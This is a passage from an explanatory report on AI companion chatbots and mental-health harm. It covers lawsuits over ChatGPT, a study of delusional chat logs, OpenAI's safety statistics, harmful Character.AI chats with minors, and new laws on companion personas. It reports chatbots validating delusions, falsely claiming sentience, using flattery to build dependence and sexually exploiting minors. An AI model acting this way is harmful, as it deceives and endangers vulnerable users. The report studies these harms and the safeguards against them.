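None of these cases has reached a verdict. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe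 that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026).

### Delusions in real conversations

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of Adams's estate has filed a separate suit in state court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate, Daily Journal reported. The judge decided only that the state case would not resolve every claim, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

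Other plaintiffs make similar claims. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In another case, a woman said the chatbot had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her while he harassed her. Bloomberg Law reported in April 2026 that a judge had ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for several weeks.

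Complete chat logs show how often the worst passages, the ones quoted in lawsuits, occur. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They found that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking and that the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of chatbot messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

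Their results fit Lu and colleagues' simulated conversation in which Qwen encouraged a user's theory of AI sentience, but they come from real users' conversations. The study can't show how common delusional conversations are, because it included only people who reported harm. It also can't show that talk of love and sentience prolonged the conversations, since longer conversations may simply be more likely to reach those subjects.

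A review in *JMIR Mental Health* links emotional chatbot use to worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts, as well as to short-term relief from loneliness. Harrison Dupré (2026) covered the review under a headline saying that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. Much of the research in the review can't separate a chatbot's effects from those of an illness that had already begun.

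### What OpenAI's figures can and cannot show

The most detailed company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many weekly users showed signs of three problems, then tested an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations about each. An automated grader judged whether the replies followed OpenAI's policies. Clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o.

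| Sign of a problem | Share of weekly users | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

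The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems. Platformer cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in a given year, and any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are unwell. Distress may also lead people to ChatGPT, as loneliness can lead them to AI companions.

Rare problems are also hard to count. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are truly at risk, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake, so

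share of flagged users truly at risk = 900 / (900 + 999) ≈ 47%

OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false positives for this reason. The system must also miss people who give no sign of their thoughts, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The results on replies are encouraging but come from OpenAI's own tests. The company chose cases on which its models were likely to fail, so a 9% failure rate on suicide does not mean that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply. Clinicians reviewing the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

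OpenAI has since worked on risks that emerge slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the software keeps for a limited time, separate from its ordinary memory of the user. If Dev spoke of suicide on Monday and asked an ambiguous question on Thursday, such a note would let the model connect the two. Safe replies in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many failures remain.

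A companion could use the same method without changing its character, because the note concerns Dev's safety, not Nora's voice. The note would have to be accurate, since a mistake could make Nora treat a healthy user as an emergency. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factuality.

In May 2026, OpenAI also introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects a user at risk with someone they chose. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that a person already in crisis may struggle to set it up.

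### Minors and companion apps

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. It defined AI companions broadly, and only about a third of respondents had used one for social interaction or relationships.

In 2025, adult testers for the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative posed as teenagers and spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and sexual exploitation was the largest category. The testers were looking for harm, so an ordinary teenager might encounter less of it, but the company's filters did not prevent these interactions.

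Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, then offered them other features, such as interactive stories. The ban did not resolve the company's legal troubles. It covered only one app, and a teenager who lost a favourite character could switch to another company's product or give a false age.

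OpenAI (2025) planned to predict which users were under 18 and direct them to a separate, more protected version of ChatGPT. A year later, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That same week, Chakarian (2026) reported a failure of the alerts meant to bring an adult into a crisis (*ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

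### What the law requires of a persona

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI whenever a reasonable person might think it human. They may not offer the chatbot without a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring suicidal users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

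The law adds protections for users the operator knows are minors. By default, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a human. The operator must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. That wording does not clearly cover written role-play that describes sex without telling the minor to do anything.

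| Law | Start date | Main rules for a companion or therapist persona |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | AI disclosure, a crisis procedure, and break reminders and sexual limits for known minors |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | A crisis procedure, and a notice to all users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy | August 2025 | No AI therapy for the public unless a licensed professional conducts it |
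| California AB 489 | 1 January 2026 | No suggestion that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed health professional |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI disclosure, unless it is obvious |

The Illinois law also bars licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Both this law and AB 489 are directly relevant to therapist characters with false credentials, because keeping such a character true to its profile can break the law. A companion that offers sympathy without claiming to treat anyone may fall outside both laws.

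China has gone further in regulating the relationship between users and AI companions. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules against designing human-like AI to create dependence or obstructing users who want to leave. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly states an intention to die. The final measures took effect in July 2026.

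US federal action has centred on investigation and proposals. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions and protect children. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced the following month, proposed banning AI companions for minors.

States are also using older consumer protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that the company falsely presented its products as safe and used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). If a court accepts the dependency argument, a persona's warmth could be used as evidence against the company that designed it.

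### Whether these safeguards work

A break reminder every three hours will miss most users, because even regular companion users rarely talk for an hour at a time. Someone who talks to Nora for an hour every night for a year might never see the reminder. New York's notice at the start of a conversation reaches more people, but they may soon ignore it.

Most users also already know they are talking to software. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that mandatory reminders of this may therefore do little good and could harm some people. Part of a companion's appeal is that it can't judge or gossip, so a reminder that it isn't human may encourage people to confide more. It could also deepen the loneliness of someone who feels close to a companion and has nobody else. If the reminder appeared just after Dev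 said that only Nora understood him, he might feel rejected.

Their argument is plausible but rests largely on indirect evidence, and it applies less to someone who has begun to believe that a chatbot is conscious. That person may need correcting, but a notice every three hours is unlikely to be enough. In Moore, Mehta and colleagues' logs, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in about one message in five. A persona that contradicts the notice hundreds of times will probably be more convincing than the notice. A rule against chatbots claiming to be sentient may therefore matter more.

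Crisis referrals are easier to justify, but their number shows little about whether they help. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many referrals they made in the previous year. OpenAI says Adam Raine received more than 100 referrals. A more useful report would also record how the chatbot behaved after each referral, especially when the user declined it and kept talking.

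Age rules depend on operators knowing which users are minors. An operator that doesn't check ages may not "know" that a user is a minor. Requiring identity documents means collecting sensitive data about everyone, including people who use a companion because it is private. Age prediction avoids the documents but will misclassify some minors as adults and some adults as minors.

Researchers could test several of these measures before legislators copy them elsewhere. They could randomly assign adult users to a notice at the start of each chat, a reminder in the companion's own voice or no reminder, then compare the groups' distress, time spent chatting and contact with other people. Suicide is too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size, so crisis procedures will need other evidence, such as independent reviews of real conversations in which a user was in danger.
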